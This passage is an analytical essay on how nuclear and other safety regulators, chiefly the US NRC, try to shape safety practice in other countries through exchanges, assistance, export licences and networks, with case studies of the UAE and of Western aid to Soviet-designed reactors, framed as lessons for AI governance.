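# How national safety regulators influence safety practice abroad, and what this offers AI governance

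## What do safety regulators do abroad, and why?

A national safety regulator is a public body with legal power to set and enforce safety rules for an industry within one country. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can order an unsafe one to shut down. The US Federal Aviation Administration does similar work for aircraft and airlines, and most countries have an agency that regulates medicines. Financial regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protect investors rather than lives, but they face many of the same difficulties abroad, and much of the research on those difficulties is about financial regulators.

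These agencies deal with hazards that often cross borders, but they have no legal power abroad. Fallout from the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread across much of Europe. A reactor design sold abroad can fail when run by an operator the home regulator has never inspected. An accident in one country can also turn voters in another against the whole industry. Regulators have therefore spent decades trying to change how other countries manage risk, without the authority to compel them. Governments now face a similar problem with advanced AI, which a few countries develop and people nearly everywhere use.

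Safety means protection against accidents, and security means protection against theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear energy, separates the two mainly by intent. Its 2022 glossary ties security to deliberate acts and safety to harm from radiation, whatever the cause. The IAEA also acknowledges that the two overlap, because a locked door or an emergency plan serves both purposes. The difference still matters for cooperation, because an account of how a pump failed helps every operator with a similar pump, while an account of how a plant guards its fuel also helps thieves.

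A safety norm is an expectation about how a risk should be managed, whether it is set in law or only followed in practice. For example, power reactors are expected to have containment buildings, and operators are expected to report near misses without being asked.

### What the IAEA can and cannot require

No international regulator has powers of its own over reactor safety, though one that did would remove the problem. Under its statute, the IAEA may write safety standards and apply them to its own operations and to projects that use its materials or help. It may apply them to a state's other nuclear activities only if that state asks. In *IAEA Technical Standards Setting*, Wolfram Tonhauser (2009), then head of the agency's nuclear and treaty law section, confirms that the standards do not bind member states. The agency also sends expert missions to review countries' practice, but their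 recommendations are not binding either.

Some of the IAEA's standards gain legal force through other international agreements. The agreements on carrying dangerous goods by road and rail, for example, include its rules for transporting radioactive material. The IAEA does have inspectors, but their job, known as safeguards, is to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Hans Blix, who led the agency at the time of Chernobyl, held that responsibility for reactor safety had to stay with national governments: "They alone can legislate. They alone exercise the power to enforce."

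### Four motives, and how they collide

The most obvious reason for a regulator to concern itself with safety abroad is to reduce risks from there, including damage to reputation. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC did. He resisted pressure from Congress and the White House to develop a small power reactor for export. According to the NRC's 2022 history, *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's International Assistance Program*, Strauss feared for American prestige if a US-supplied reactor in Spain, say, blew up because its operators lacked training.

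Regulators also go abroad to learn. Serious failures are rare, so any one country has few of its own to study. According to an older description of the NRC's international work, from when the agency had arrangements with regulators in 34 countries, a main benefit of foreign cooperation is that it gives the agency much more operating experience to draw on than the United States has alone and lets it resolve safety questions more cheaply.

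Regulators also work abroad because their countries rely on foreign suppliers. When medicines are made overseas, the regulator needs either to inspect the factory itself or to rely on a nearby regulator whose inspections it trusts. Importers of nuclear technology had the same need in the 1970s, when there were no international reactor standards and buyers had to rely on those of the seller's country. Mexico asked the NRC to help with inspection during the construction of its Laguna Verde plant, after American contractors had taken over managing the project.

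Finally, governments use regulators to advance commercial and diplomatic goals. Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civil nuclear technology, had paid for 26 research reactors abroad by 1962. It was meant to build goodwill abroad during the Cold War and to open a market while American firms still had a technical lead. US light-water reactors later outsold foreign designs by two to one. Officials thought these aims were compatible with safety and arms control, because buyers of American reactors and fuel also accepted American and IAEA controls.

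Conflicts soon arose, as when Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, wanted to export a reactor to a site in the Philippines 12 miles from the US naval base at Subic Bay. Environmental groups petitioned the NRC to assess the plant's effects on the surrounding country before licensing the export. The commissioners believed that such an assessment would intrude on the Philippine government's authority over its own public health and safety. They approved the licence after considering only the effects on US territory and on the global commons, such as the oceans. The majority answered the safety concern by pointing to training that the NRC could offer Philippine staff.

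Helping another country carries a risk for the regulator that helps. Richard Kennedy, an NRC commissioner, worried that a country with little ability to assess a reactor might treat any praise from "the great United States guys" as proof that all was well. Before Chernobyl, the NRC also had to justify its international work mainly by the benefit at home, because fees from American licence holders paid for part of it. In its 2022 history, the agency acknowledges that assistance to other countries "usually does not bring direct, tangible benefits to the NRC". A regulator with a strictly domestic mandate will tend to favour exchanges with advanced countries, from which it learns most, over help to weak ones, where the danger may be greatest.

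### The methods

| Method | What the regulator offers or withholds | What the other side must do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange arrangement | Accident analyses, research, software, staff visits | Share its own information in return; usually no legal duty |
| Regulatory assistance | Training, advice, equipment or money | Ask for help and assign people to use it |
| Peer review | Assessment by experts from foreign counterparts | Open files and sites, then decide whether to act on the advice |
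| Joint review | A share of the work of examining one design | Examine the same design and take its own decision |
| Reliance | Acceptance of another regulator's findings in place of some of its own work | Do work good enough to trust, and show how |
| Export condition | Permission to sell technology or materials abroad | Accept limits on use, or outside oversight |
| Market-access condition | Entry for foreign firms, goods or services | Meet a safety requirement before entry |
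| Regulator network | Regular contact, common guidance, professional standing | Take part, and carry agreed practices into its own rules |

The methods differ most in the consequences of refusal. A government that ignores a peer reviewer's advice loses little beyond some standing among other governments, while an airline barred from landing in a large market loses revenue from the first day. Only the export and market-access conditions carry that kind of penalty, and a regulator can use them only if its country has something that others badly want.

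Regulators seldom use only one method. The NRC, for instance, uses its exchange arrangements to share warnings about possible safety problems, conduct joint research, and assist countries that are starting a nuclear programme.

### How regulator networks are supposed to work

A regulator network is a standing group of national agencies that deal with each other directly, without a treaty between their states. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* attributes their growth to gaps left by treaties. Governments failed to create a world competition authority in 1947, and the supervision of banks and securities markets also stayed national, so the regulators formed their own informal groups. The survey chapter *Regulatory Networks* (2013) also finds such groups in aviation, telecommunications and data privacy.

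The best-known theory of these networks comes from the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter, who argued in *The Real New World Order* (1997) that the state was separating into its working parts (courts, agencies, legislatures) rather than disappearing, and that each part now dealt with its counterparts abroad. Agencies usually record the relationship in a memorandum of understanding, a good-faith agreement that needs no legislative vote. Slaughter's main example was the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers whose decisions are not binding. In 1988 it agreed how much capital banks must hold, and its members then put the rule into force in their own countries.

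Slaughter, in *A New World Order* (2004), points out that officials in a network can only persuade one another, but those who are persuaded return to agencies that can impose fines and bans. She distinguishes information networks, which share knowledge and training, from enforcement networks, which help members catch offenders, and harmonisation networks, which try to make national rules alike. Most contact between safety regulators takes place through information networks, where it is hardest to trace how discussion leads to action.

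Kal Raustiala, a legal scholar whose work Slaughter builds on, studied networks in securities, competition and environmental regulation and concluded that they spread rules from powerful states to weaker ones, which he called regulatory export. The SEC trained hundreds of foreign officials a year in its own methods, and one regulator told Raustiala that this spread the "regulatory gospel" of American securities law. If a foreign agency lacked the legal power to cooperate on the SEC's terms, the SEC generally asked it to obtain new legislation. The US Environmental Protection Agency ran more than 20 courses for foreign regulators, who were also shown equipment made by American firms.

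Raustiala explains why the weaker side goes along with an idea from the economics of telephones, that each new subscriber makes the network more useful to everyone already on it. If many agencies share information and pursue offenders for one another, an agency outside the group loses by staying out, and joining requires it, among other things, to adopt compatible rules. Many countries were also building a regulator from nothing and wanted a model to copy, so they flooded the American agencies with requests.

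Raustiala expected the pull towards a single model to be strongest where one agency dominates its field, as the SEC did in securities regulation. In competition policy, American authorities had a serious rival in the European Commission, and the European model prevailed in Eastern Europe. Slaughter adds that contact between regulators can also lead to what she calls informed divergence, where a regulator who understands a foreign rule rejects it for good local reasons.

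It is less clear how far this applies to physical safety. A securities fraudster can flee to another jurisdiction, so the SEC gains directly each time a foreign agency becomes able to help. A badly run reactor can't move, so its neighbours gain if it improves, but a regulator on another continent gains mostly information. The telephone analogy therefore seems weaker for reactors than for fraud, and is probably strongest in safety fields with heavy cross-border traffic, such as aviation. Slaughter conceded in 2004 that nobody had good evidence of how much national rules had converged or whether networks were the cause, though statistical tests came later.

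### The accountability objection

If networks do change national rules, someone should be accountable for the changes. *Disaggregated Sovereignty* (Slaughter, 2004) collects criticisms of these networks. Antonio Perez called them rule by Platonic guardians, experts who treat political choices as technical ones. Philip Alston saw a move away from national politics into "back rooms". Sol Picciotto attributed their lack of legitimacy to their informality and confidentiality, which also attract the officials who take part. Weaker countries complain that some networks exclude them and that others admit them but steadily press them to adopt the strong members' practices.

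Slaughter (2003), in *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy*, argues that networks of regulators have power through the information they pass on, even though any new rule must still go through the normal process at home. An official under pressure who must choose a rule, and justify the choice to a superior, will choose the model code that an international group of regulators has already approved. She therefore rejects the defence that networks only exchange information, although it would suit her case.

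She replies that the officials remain national officials, and that democracies already face the problem of controlling unelected civil servants. She proposes that governments treat foreign contacts as part of every regulator's job and hold officials accountable for them as they do for domestic work. She also wants the networks to operate publicly, with proper websites, and legislators to form their own networks to oversee them.

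This answers the complaint about voters better than the complaint about power. Congress can question the SEC about what it promotes abroad, but the legislature of a small country that has imported the SEC's rules has no such power. Slaughter grants that members of a network may still not be heard, and asks networks to publish fair membership criteria and give every member a chance to shape the agenda. Safety regulators also find it harder to be open, because some of the information they exchange is commercially secret or would help an attacker.

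### From contact to fewer accidents

A claim that a regulator has "influenced" safety abroad can refer to any of four successive steps: contact between the agencies, a changed rule, changed practice, or fewer accidents. Evidence that one step happened does not show that the next did.

Contact between regulators and a change in rules often occur together without one causing the other. After a disaster, governments tighten their laws and send delegations to each other, and they would do both without any persuasion. Countries that have already decided to reform are also the most likely to ask for training. Counts of formal promises are weak evidence of changed practice too. Tonhauser cites as a success the 94 states that had made a political commitment to follow the IAEA's code on radioactive sources, but that figure doesn't show how many of them changed a law or sent out an inspector.

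A new rule may go unused. Slaughter says a major obstacle to regulation across borders is that many developing countries cannot turn paper rules into changed behaviour. Ivan Selin, who chaired the NRC in the early 1990s, said that assistance to former communist countries would succeed once their regulators had "the authority and the will" to shut down plants for safety violations. A statute can give regulators the authority, but they show the will only when they close a plant that the country needs for electricity. Like statutes, technical tools can give a false impression of safety. Jack Ramsey, an NRC official, worried that some governments wanted Western methods for calculating accident risk so that they could "cook" the numbers and keep old reactors running.

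The effect of foreign help on severe accidents is the hardest to test, because these accidents are so rare. Suppose a country runs 50 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident in any year. The chance of a decade without one is about 95 per cent. If foreign help halves the risk, that chance rises to about 97.5 per cent. If the risk is actually ten times the original estimate, the chance is still about 61 per cent. Ten years without a severe accident therefore cannot show whether the help worked, and investigators have to rely on indirect signs such as equipment failures, inspection findings and forced shutdowns. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined American aid to Soviet-designed reactors and found its safety value difficult to measure.

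Airlines fly often enough for accident rates to show a trend within a few years. But those rates also fall when an airline buys newer aircraft or a country installs better radar, even if no foreign regulator has visited.

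## How does the US nuclear regulator try to change practice abroad?

American law gives the NRC few duties outside the United States. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave the NRC only one international task, licensing nuclear exports. Law and treaties now require some other international work, according to the NRC's *International Programs* page, and the rest is discretionary.

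The NRC was set up to judge American reactors independently, but abroad it has long worked within the government's foreign policy. In a 2014 policy statement, the commissioners justified its international work by tying it to the agency's safety mission and to US foreign policy. A May 2025 directive requires staff to keep all of this work consistent with government policy, and the Office of International Programs must approve every foreign trip (NRC, 2025).

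### Information, people and software

The NRC's basic instrument is the technical exchange arrangement. It says it has these arrangements with 50 countries, plus Euratom (the European Union's nuclear body) and Taiwan's representative office in the United States, but its list, last updated in November 2023, includes 52 countries. The list includes China but not Russia. Some partners, such as Ghana and Kenya, have no power reactors.

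Regulators also lend each other staff. The Atomic Energy Commission began taking foreign assignees in 1962. Their own governments or the IAEA usually paid for them, so the agency gained skilled labour for free. According to the NRC's history of its assistance work, most long-term assignees came from countries with advanced programmes, although officials had seen the scheme as a cheap way to help developing ones. The NRC still takes assignees, each under a security plan. Americans also go abroad; Victor Hall, whom the NRC (2026) chose in May to run its international office, once worked at the French regulator.

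The NRC's computer codes may have a more lasting effect. These programs predict how a reactor would behave if, say, a pipe broke and the core lost its cooling water. Few countries can afford the decades of experiments behind them. The NRC shares its codes with foreign partners, who pay towards the research and report how well the codes reproduce their own tests and incidents. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists $1.8 million from foreign research agreements in 2025 and an estimated $2.4 million in 2027. A regulator that checks a plant with an NRC code also adopts some American judgements about how to model an accident. Nobody seems to have measured how much this changes regulators' decisions.

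Countries with little to offer in return can ask for regulatory assistance. In 2008 the NRC set up a programme to train new nuclear power regulators, at first in Armenia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam and later in more than a dozen countries. Polish officials, who are preparing for their country's first power reactors, reviewed a simulated licence application.

A sister programme covers the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use. About 20 countries track their sources with a database the NRC helped develop, and Armenia wrote a law and set up a national registry, identifying about 1,300 sources. The registry is fairly good evidence of changed practice, because someone had to find and record each source. For the reactor training, the NRC's history mostly lists workshops and participating countries.

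Paying for assistance abroad has been awkward for the NRC for decades, because most of its budget comes from licence holders' fees, and those licence holders gain little from a better regulator in a country such as Armenia. The agency therefore depended on money from other parts of government, an arrangement Commissioner Edward McGaffigan likened to holding out "a tin cup". In 2008, Congress began to fund the work on radioactive sources directly, with $2.15 million.

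The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors, exempted licence holders from paying for "international nuclear export and innovation activities". The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts these at $20.6 million and other international work at $1.7 million. Together, these are less than the $31.4 million of international work that the agency kept out of fees the year before. For 2027, the NRC has requested $16.1 million for the export and innovation work, under 2 per cent of its proposed budget.

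### Influence as a stated aim

The NRC's *International Strategy 2021-2025* aimed to use the agency's reputation to influence safety and security regimes abroad, and to focus on contacts that help its work at home. Its five objectives were to carry out the NRC's legal duties well, align its work with US foreign policy, build partnerships in regions that matter to the US, lead in international bodies, and assist weaker regulators. This assistance was meant to help countries new to nuclear power build sound regulators, whatever reactor technology they chose.

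Nearly all of the strategy's detailed goals are actions for the NRC, such as placing staff in senior posts at international organisations, and none is a change in another country that someone could check afterwards. Some of the strategy is also defensive. The NRC expected other IAEA members to press for the elimination of all risk from radiation and for binding treaties in place of voluntary guidance, which it considered inconsistent with US law and its own rules. It wanted its staff involved while drafts could still change.

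The strategy has expired, and the NRC does not appear to have published a replacement. Its website still displayed the old strategy in May 2026. In practice, the ADVANCE Act, the president's executive orders and the annual budget now set the agency's direction.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is equally open about wanting influence. Its *Strategic Framework for International Engagement to 2025* gives four reasons for working abroad: to shape international standards, to enhance ONR's reputation "as a world-leading regulator", to learn, and to help other countries reach the same standards. The first reason is partly self-interested, because international standards feed into British regulation. British law sets goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them, an approach that ONR calls unique internationally, so ONR has reason to make sure that international standards fit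 it.

ONR also accepts influence from others. It belongs to an association of mainly western European nuclear regulators and has committed to applying the group's agreed safety levels in Britain. The NRC went less far in its strategy, which described keeping American rules consistent with international standards while trying to influence those standards. In August 2026, ONR still described its work in the framework's terms.

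### What an export licence can require

Export licensing gives the NRC its only legal hold over nuclear programmes abroad, and it shares control of exports with three government departments.

| Step | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement ("123 agreement") | State Department negotiates with the Energy Department's agreement and the NRC's advice; the president approves; Congress can block | The general terms for nuclear trade with a country |
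| Technology authorisation | Energy Department, with the State Department's agreement | Designs, know-how and technical services |
| NRC export licence | NRC, after a judgement from the executive branch | Reactors, major components and fuel |
| Commerce licence | Commerce Department | Turbines, generators and goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses |

A US company may export a reactor or its fuel only to a country that has a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that requires it. The partner country agrees to accept IAEA safeguards, not to use what it receives for explosives, and to protect it against theft. It also needs US consent to enrich or reprocess material supplied under the agreement or to transfer that material to a third country. The president sends the agreement to Congress, and it can take effect after about 90 days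 of session unless Congress votes to stop it. In May 2025, President Trump told the State Department to pursue at least 20 new agreements by January 2029.

Countries that are not ready for a full agreement can sign a less formal memorandum. A former State Department official who helped introduce these memoranda argues in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that they let a country build ties with American experts and adopt good safety and security practice while still deciding whether to have nuclear power.

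Once a 123 agreement is in force, a company that wants to sell a reactor abroad applies to the NRC. The executive branch, through the State Department, advises whether the export would harm US defence and security. The NRC checks that the sale meets the legal conditions against weapons use, then decides whether to approve it.

The president can overrule a refusal to license exports. In 1980 the commissioners unanimously refused to license fuel exports for India's Tarapur reactors, because India had not opened all its nuclear facilities to international safeguards. President Carter authorised the shipments, and the Senate narrowly let his decision stand.

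Nearly all these conditions concern weapons and theft, and none requires the buyer to run the reactor safely. In the 1970s, members of Congress wanted the NRC to certify exported reactors, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Marc Rowden, who chaired the NRC in 1977, wanted to help the buyer's regulator improve rather than veto the sale. The commissioners took the same view three years later when they considered the Westinghouse reactor for the Philippines. The Philippines built the plant but never loaded its fuel, so the plant never showed whether the NRC's training would have been enough. Exports have therefore given the United States strong influence over safeguards and security abroad, but the NRC still has to persuade other countries to improve safety.

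### A regulator built with borrowed parts

The United Arab Emirates set up a nuclear regulator from scratch while it was choosing its first reactors, and the result looks American at first sight. In 2009 it signed a 123 agreement with the United States, in which it gave up domestic enrichment and reprocessing. That year it also passed a law creating the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). FANR's first director general was William Travers, previously the NRC's most senior staff official, and it recruited other experienced regulators from several countries.

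FANR based its safety regulations on IAEA standards rather than US rules. The UAE government then bought four South Korean reactors for a site at Barakah, and FANR used the Korean regulator's review of the same design at a plant in South Korea. This let it concentrate on what was different at Barakah, such as the warm seawater and the dust.

The Korean design draws on an American one that the NRC certified in 1997. FANR's model combined IAEA rules, a safety assessment that rested partly on Korean work, and leadership with NRC experience.

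FANR licensed construction of the first two units in July 2012, about a year and a half after receiving the application. It issued the first operating licence in February 2020, roughly three years later than planned, partly because the operator needed more time to prepare its staff. The delay suggests that the government was willing to wait for a trained workforce, but it is weaker evidence that FANR would shut a plant that now supplies a large share of the country's electricity. Few newcomers to nuclear power could copy the UAE's method, because few could afford to hire as many experienced foreigners.

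### What Russia and China offer their customers

Russia exports more reactors than any other country, and regulatory help usually comes with the sale. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, can offer finance, fuel, training and advice on nuclear infrastructure as a package. Russia's regulator, Rostekhnadzor, cooperates with its counterparts in customer countries such as Belarus, Bangladesh and Turkey, and can pass on its experience of licensing similar designs. Regulators from countries with Russian-designed pressurised-water reactors have had their own forum since the 1990s. China has so far built power reactors abroad only in Pakistan, whose regulator has a long-standing cooperation agreement with China's.

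A newcomer has good reason to accept help from the seller's regulator, which already knows the design and has often reviewed an earlier plant of the same type. The UAE relied on South Korea for this reason. But the new regulator may come to depend on the seller's country for training and knowledge of the plant. This risk is greater at Akkuyu in Turkey, because Rosatom's companies own the plant as well as supplying it. Turkish inspectors therefore have to police a Russian state company with help from Russia's regulator.

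American officials have been harsher, warning, according to the NRC's history, that rival powers sell reactors on permissive financing terms and with questionable safety and regulatory standards. This is a competitor's judgement, and the history cites official speeches and strategies for it, not inspection results. A fair test would compare how often regulators in customer countries have delayed or refused something the seller wanted, but no such comparison seems to exist.

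A country buying a reactor could in principle ask a regulator with no stake in the sale to help review it. In the 1970s, Middle Eastern governments asked the NRC to help review reactors they had bought from Europe. American diplomats liked the idea, but the NRC's commissioners were wary of putting the agency's name on reviews it had played only a small part in.

### Can a regulator help to sell reactors?

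Congress created the NRC as a separate regulator partly because the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety. Abroad, the two roles were never fully separated. Well into the 1980s, the NRC prioritized requests for help from countries that had bought American reactors, such as South Korea, Brazil and Mexico. It adopted the principle of assisting countries whatever technology they used only after the Soviet collapse, when it began helping regulators of Soviet-designed plants. The 2021 strategy still described the agency as "non-promotional".

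The ADVANCE Act blurred that line. Its section on international work covers export licensing and help for foreign regulators, and it funds both under a heading that begins with exports. The act also led the NRC to rewrite its mission statement, which since January 2025 has included "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Elsewhere in the U.S. Code, a single definition of "civil nuclear" activity covers plant regulation as well as construction, fuel services and financing.

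The NRC's descriptions of its assistance have changed too. Its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 million for international work on new reactors, and one stated purpose is to strengthen foreign regulators to "accelerate the adoption of U.S. nuclear technologies". The NRC's *Office of International Programs* page now links help for foreign regulators to the stable conditions that American reactors need abroad. At the agency's 2026 conference, its international staff coordinated a session in which a Commerce Department official spoke about using government advocacy to win opportunities for US industry.

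A reasonable defence of the NRC's assistance is that training a country's regulator serves both safety and sales, because a country that cannot regulate a reactor should not buy one. The NRC also leaves the selling to other departments, and a government that has learned to review a licence application can still choose a French or Korean design. US departments have said that the NRC's assistance makes American companies more competitive because it raises regulatory standards.

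The problem is more likely to be which countries get help. If the aim is to spread American reactors, the NRC has less reason to help a weak regulator overseeing a Russian plant than a capable one in a promising market, even though the Russian plant may be more dangerous. The advice could also get worse, because an NRC instructor who knows of a weakness in an American design might hesitate to dwell on it in front of a possible customer. The published documents show that the purpose has changed, but they contain no case in which the NRC softened a safety judgement to help a sale. Comparing the lists of countries that received help before and after 2024 would be a better test of whether the new purpose has affected the NRC's work.

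### The dispute over independence

Two executive orders in 2025 changed the NRC's relationship with the president. The first, in February, placed the rules of independent agencies under White House review. The NRC must now submit its regulatory actions at every stage to a White House office, which decides whether they need a full review before publication. The second, in May, applied only to the NRC and called for a wholesale revision of its regulations. The revision was to include deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping existing ones running, enforced by caps on fees. The order also required the NRC to reconsider the assumption behind most radiation rules, that any dose carries a risk proportional to its size.

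In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman. Hanson said the president had given no cause and had acted against existing law.

The NRC is also shrinking. Its 2027 budget request would leave it with 2,606 staff posts, 7 per cent fewer than in 2026, and would cut reactor research, which supports the codes that foreign regulators use. The commissioners have approved cuts to routine inspections, which the law firm Morgan Lewis estimates will reduce resources by about 38 per cent for safety inspections and 50 per cent for security inspections.

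The government argues that the old system protected people against remote risks and ignored the downsides of not building reactors. The May order points out that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. In the government's view, slow and expensive reviews weakened the American industry and left the world market to rivals. Such reviews could also weaken the NRC's influence abroad, because foreign buyers like to see a design licensed and running in its home country, and a regulator that seldom approves anything new has little recent experience to share.

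Critics reply that an NRC approval is worth having because the agency is independent. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the agency from 2012 to 2014, called the February order an assault on that independence. A commission of the Japanese parliament had earlier traced the 2011 Fukushima accident to collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The NRC itself told former Soviet states throughout the 1990s that a regulator must be independent, capable and free to enforce its rules.

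The orders do not determine the result of any single licence review, and the commission can meet a deadline by refusing an application. But a commissioner who faces a fixed deadline and can be removed without a stated reason is less free to ask for more evidence. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a quick approval reflects an efficient review or a hurried one.

Foreign regulators have said little about this in public, but they rarely criticise one another openly, so their silence is weak evidence of approval. Cooperation has continued, and in September 2025 the British and American governments agreed to make more use of each other's reactor reviews. If foreign regulators lost trust in the NRC, the first sign would probably be that they repeated analyses they once accepted from it. They may have to repeat some anyway if the NRC abandons the usual assumption about low radiation doses and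 they keep it, because its findings would then rest on different limits from theirs.

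## Did Western assistance make Soviet-designed reactors safer?

In the 1990s, Western governments tried to reduce the danger from dozens of Soviet-designed reactors, in one of the biggest trials of regulatory assistance. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, audited the American share of this work in 1994, 1996 and 2000. The European Union (EU) later made closure of the worst reactors a condition of membership for three of the countries receiving help, so advice and pressure can be compared at some of the same reactors.

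The Chernobyl reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 contaminated more than 60,000 square miles of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. That August, the Soviet scientist Valery Legasov described the accident in detail at an IAEA meeting and said his country wanted international cooperation on reactor safety. The IAEA began reviewing the oldest Soviet pressurised-water reactors in 1990 and extended the reviews to the other Soviet designs in 1992, according to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World*, an account from the mid-1990s.

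### Why 25 reactors caused the most concern

Western experts worried most about two designs. The RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, uses graphite to keep the chain reaction going and water to carry away the heat. If the water boils off, the reaction can speed up. Soviet engineers reduced this flaw after 1986. The VVER-440 Model 230 was the oldest kind of Soviet pressurised-water reactor still running. Its emergency cooling could not handle a large break in the main cooling circuit, and the rooms around the reactor were far from airtight.

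Neither design has a proper containment structure, the last barrier against a release of radioactive material. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1994), both also had poor fire protection and unreliable control systems. Western experts generally agreed that 25 of the 58 Soviet-designed reactors then running fell well below international standards and were too expensive to upgrade to those standards. The newer VVERs were better, and the largest had containment structures like those of Western reactors.

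The people running and inspecting the plants were struggling too. After the Soviet Union broke up, most of the expertise was in Russia, and the other new states had to set up their own regulators. In October 1999, workers at Chernobyl and at Khmelnytskyi, another Ukrainian plant, had gone two months without pay. The head of Ukraine's regulator said its staff earned $40 to $80 a month.

### A plan without closing dates

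In July 1992 the Group of Seven (G7), the largest industrial democracies, agreed a plan to make Soviet-designed reactors safer. Donors would improve the way plants were run, make quick technical repairs and strengthen regulators. In the longer term, they would consider upgrading the newer reactors and replacing the riskiest with other sources of energy. The G7 wanted the riskiest reactors to close as soon as practicable, but set no dates and did not make its help conditional on closure.

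The work started slowly. By May 1994 donors had reported projects worth about $785 million, but had completed only $57 million worth. Western contractors feared ruinous lawsuits if an accident happened at a plant where they had worked. The organisation running Brookhaven National Laboratory, which managed the American projects, refused some of the work for that reason. Officials from the recipient countries complained that the EU's programmes were cumbersome, and some thought the programmes did more for Western contractors than for safety. EU officials replied that they had to study the reactors before setting priorities.

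Two years later, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) found delays in 11 of the 13 American projects it examined. In October 1994, Russian customs officers impounded 100 American fire suits on their way to the Smolensk plant because nobody had paid import duty, although the two governments had agreed that such equipment would enter duty-free. A court gave the suits to a city fire department about 100 miles away. The firefighters there noticed the name of the plant's fire brigade on the backs and sent the suits on, almost a year after they reached Russia.

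The early stages of a project to write new emergency instructions mistakenly left out the Russian regulator and the reactor design institute, both of which had a part in approving the instructions. The existing Soviet instructions required operators to work out the cause of a problem before acting. The new ones told them how to stabilise the reactor based on its visible symptoms, an approach that American plants had adopted after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1992 a US official told Congress that the Novovoronezh plant in Russia would have 35 of the new instructions in use by mid-1993. By March 1996 the Russian authorities had approved only 22, for one reactor.

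### Who paid, and for what

The most thorough of the three audits is GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (April 2000). By then there were 59 Soviet-designed reactors at 18 plants, and 25 were still of greatest concern: 14 RBMKs and 11 of the oldest VVERs. The United States and 20 other countries and international organisations had contributed about $1.9 billion. The EU gave the most, followed by the United States with about $545 million.

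The United States put $101 million of its money into funds run by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which lends to former communist countries. The other $444 million was for the Energy Department and the NRC, which had spent $357 million of it by September 1999.

The Energy Department accounted for about $324 million of this spending. It trained plant staff and supplied equipment, including fire doors, screens that brought a plant's main safety readings together, and simulators that copied a reactor's control room. The NRC spent about $33 million, or 9 per cent of the total, on strengthening the regulators. It trained inspectors, advised on nuclear law and set up emergency centres in Russia and Ukraine. Regulators also received simplified simulators for learning how a plant behaves.

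### What the auditors found

Experts from 32 countries and international organisations met in Vienna in June 1999 to assess a decade of work. They concluded that regulators had become more independent and technically competent, and that plants were better run. They thought governments still needed to give their regulators enough money and power to enforce the rules. The American delegation was more critical, seeing real progress in adopting Western safety practices only in Hungary, the Czech Republic and, to some extent, Slovakia. It ranked Russia last.

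Donors and recipients at this meeting both had reasons to report success, and a US State Department official chaired it. The poor verdict on Russia is more convincing than the general praise because it reflected badly on a programme the United States was helping to fund.

GAO's figures also show that progress did not follow the money.

| Country | Soviet-designed reactors | Of greatest concern | Aid by November 1999 | Aid per reactor |
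|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 24 | 15 | $734m | about $31m |
| Ukraine | 14 | 1 | $629m | about $45m |
| Bulgaria | 6 | 4 | $132m | about $22m |
| Lithuania | 2 | 2 | $123m | about $62m |
| Slovakia | 4 | 2 | $56m | about $14m |
| Czech Republic | 4 | 0 | $50m | about $13m |
| Hungary | 4 | 0 | $42m | about $11m |
| Armenia | 1 | 1 | $32m | about $32m |

The three countries that made the most progress received the least aid per reactor. Donors sent more aid where the problems were worse, so this does not show that the aid was useless. Hungary and the Czech Republic, for example, had none of the 25 riskiest reactors. All three countries also had healthier economies than Russia or Ukraine and hoped to join the EU. Their progress suggests that a country's own money and motives mattered more than the amount of foreign help.

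Some of the help changed how staff ran the reactors. Staff at Khmelnytskyi told GAO that they had learned everything from books until the Americans gave them a simulator in 1998. They said training on it later helped them handle a real incident without shutting the reactor down, which avoided $600,000 in lost electricity sales. American officials also credited work on the new emergency instructions with helping operators at a Ukrainian reactor control a leak of cooling water before the reactor overheated. Both accounts come from people involved in the programme, but they describe specific incidents.

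Other improvements stopped when the money ran out. Ukrainian plants still needed about 2,000 metal fire doors to replace wooden ones, but a Ukrainian company that made them had halted production because the plants could not pay. In Bulgaria, foreign teams cleaned up and rewired the Kozloduy plant in the early 1990s with help from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body. Several outside experts thought the plant was safer, but an IAEA official said the Bulgarians' commitment to safety declined as the foreigners left.

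Nobody could say by how much the risk of an accident had fallen. The plants had only recently begun to record standard safety data, so there was no reliable baseline. The Energy Department instead reported what it had delivered, such as seven simulators and training for more than 6,000 operators. The NRC counted the regulators it had trained and collected examples of new regulations.

At the Vienna meeting, Lithuanian officials cited the estimated accident frequency at one of their RBMKs as proof that it had become safer. Several American experts found this misleading because such estimates vary widely with the data and software used. According to the Energy Department, these calculations are valuable for finding a plant's weak points, but the final figure means little without a complete assessment and outside review.

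### Did the NRC's help produce regulators who could close a plant?

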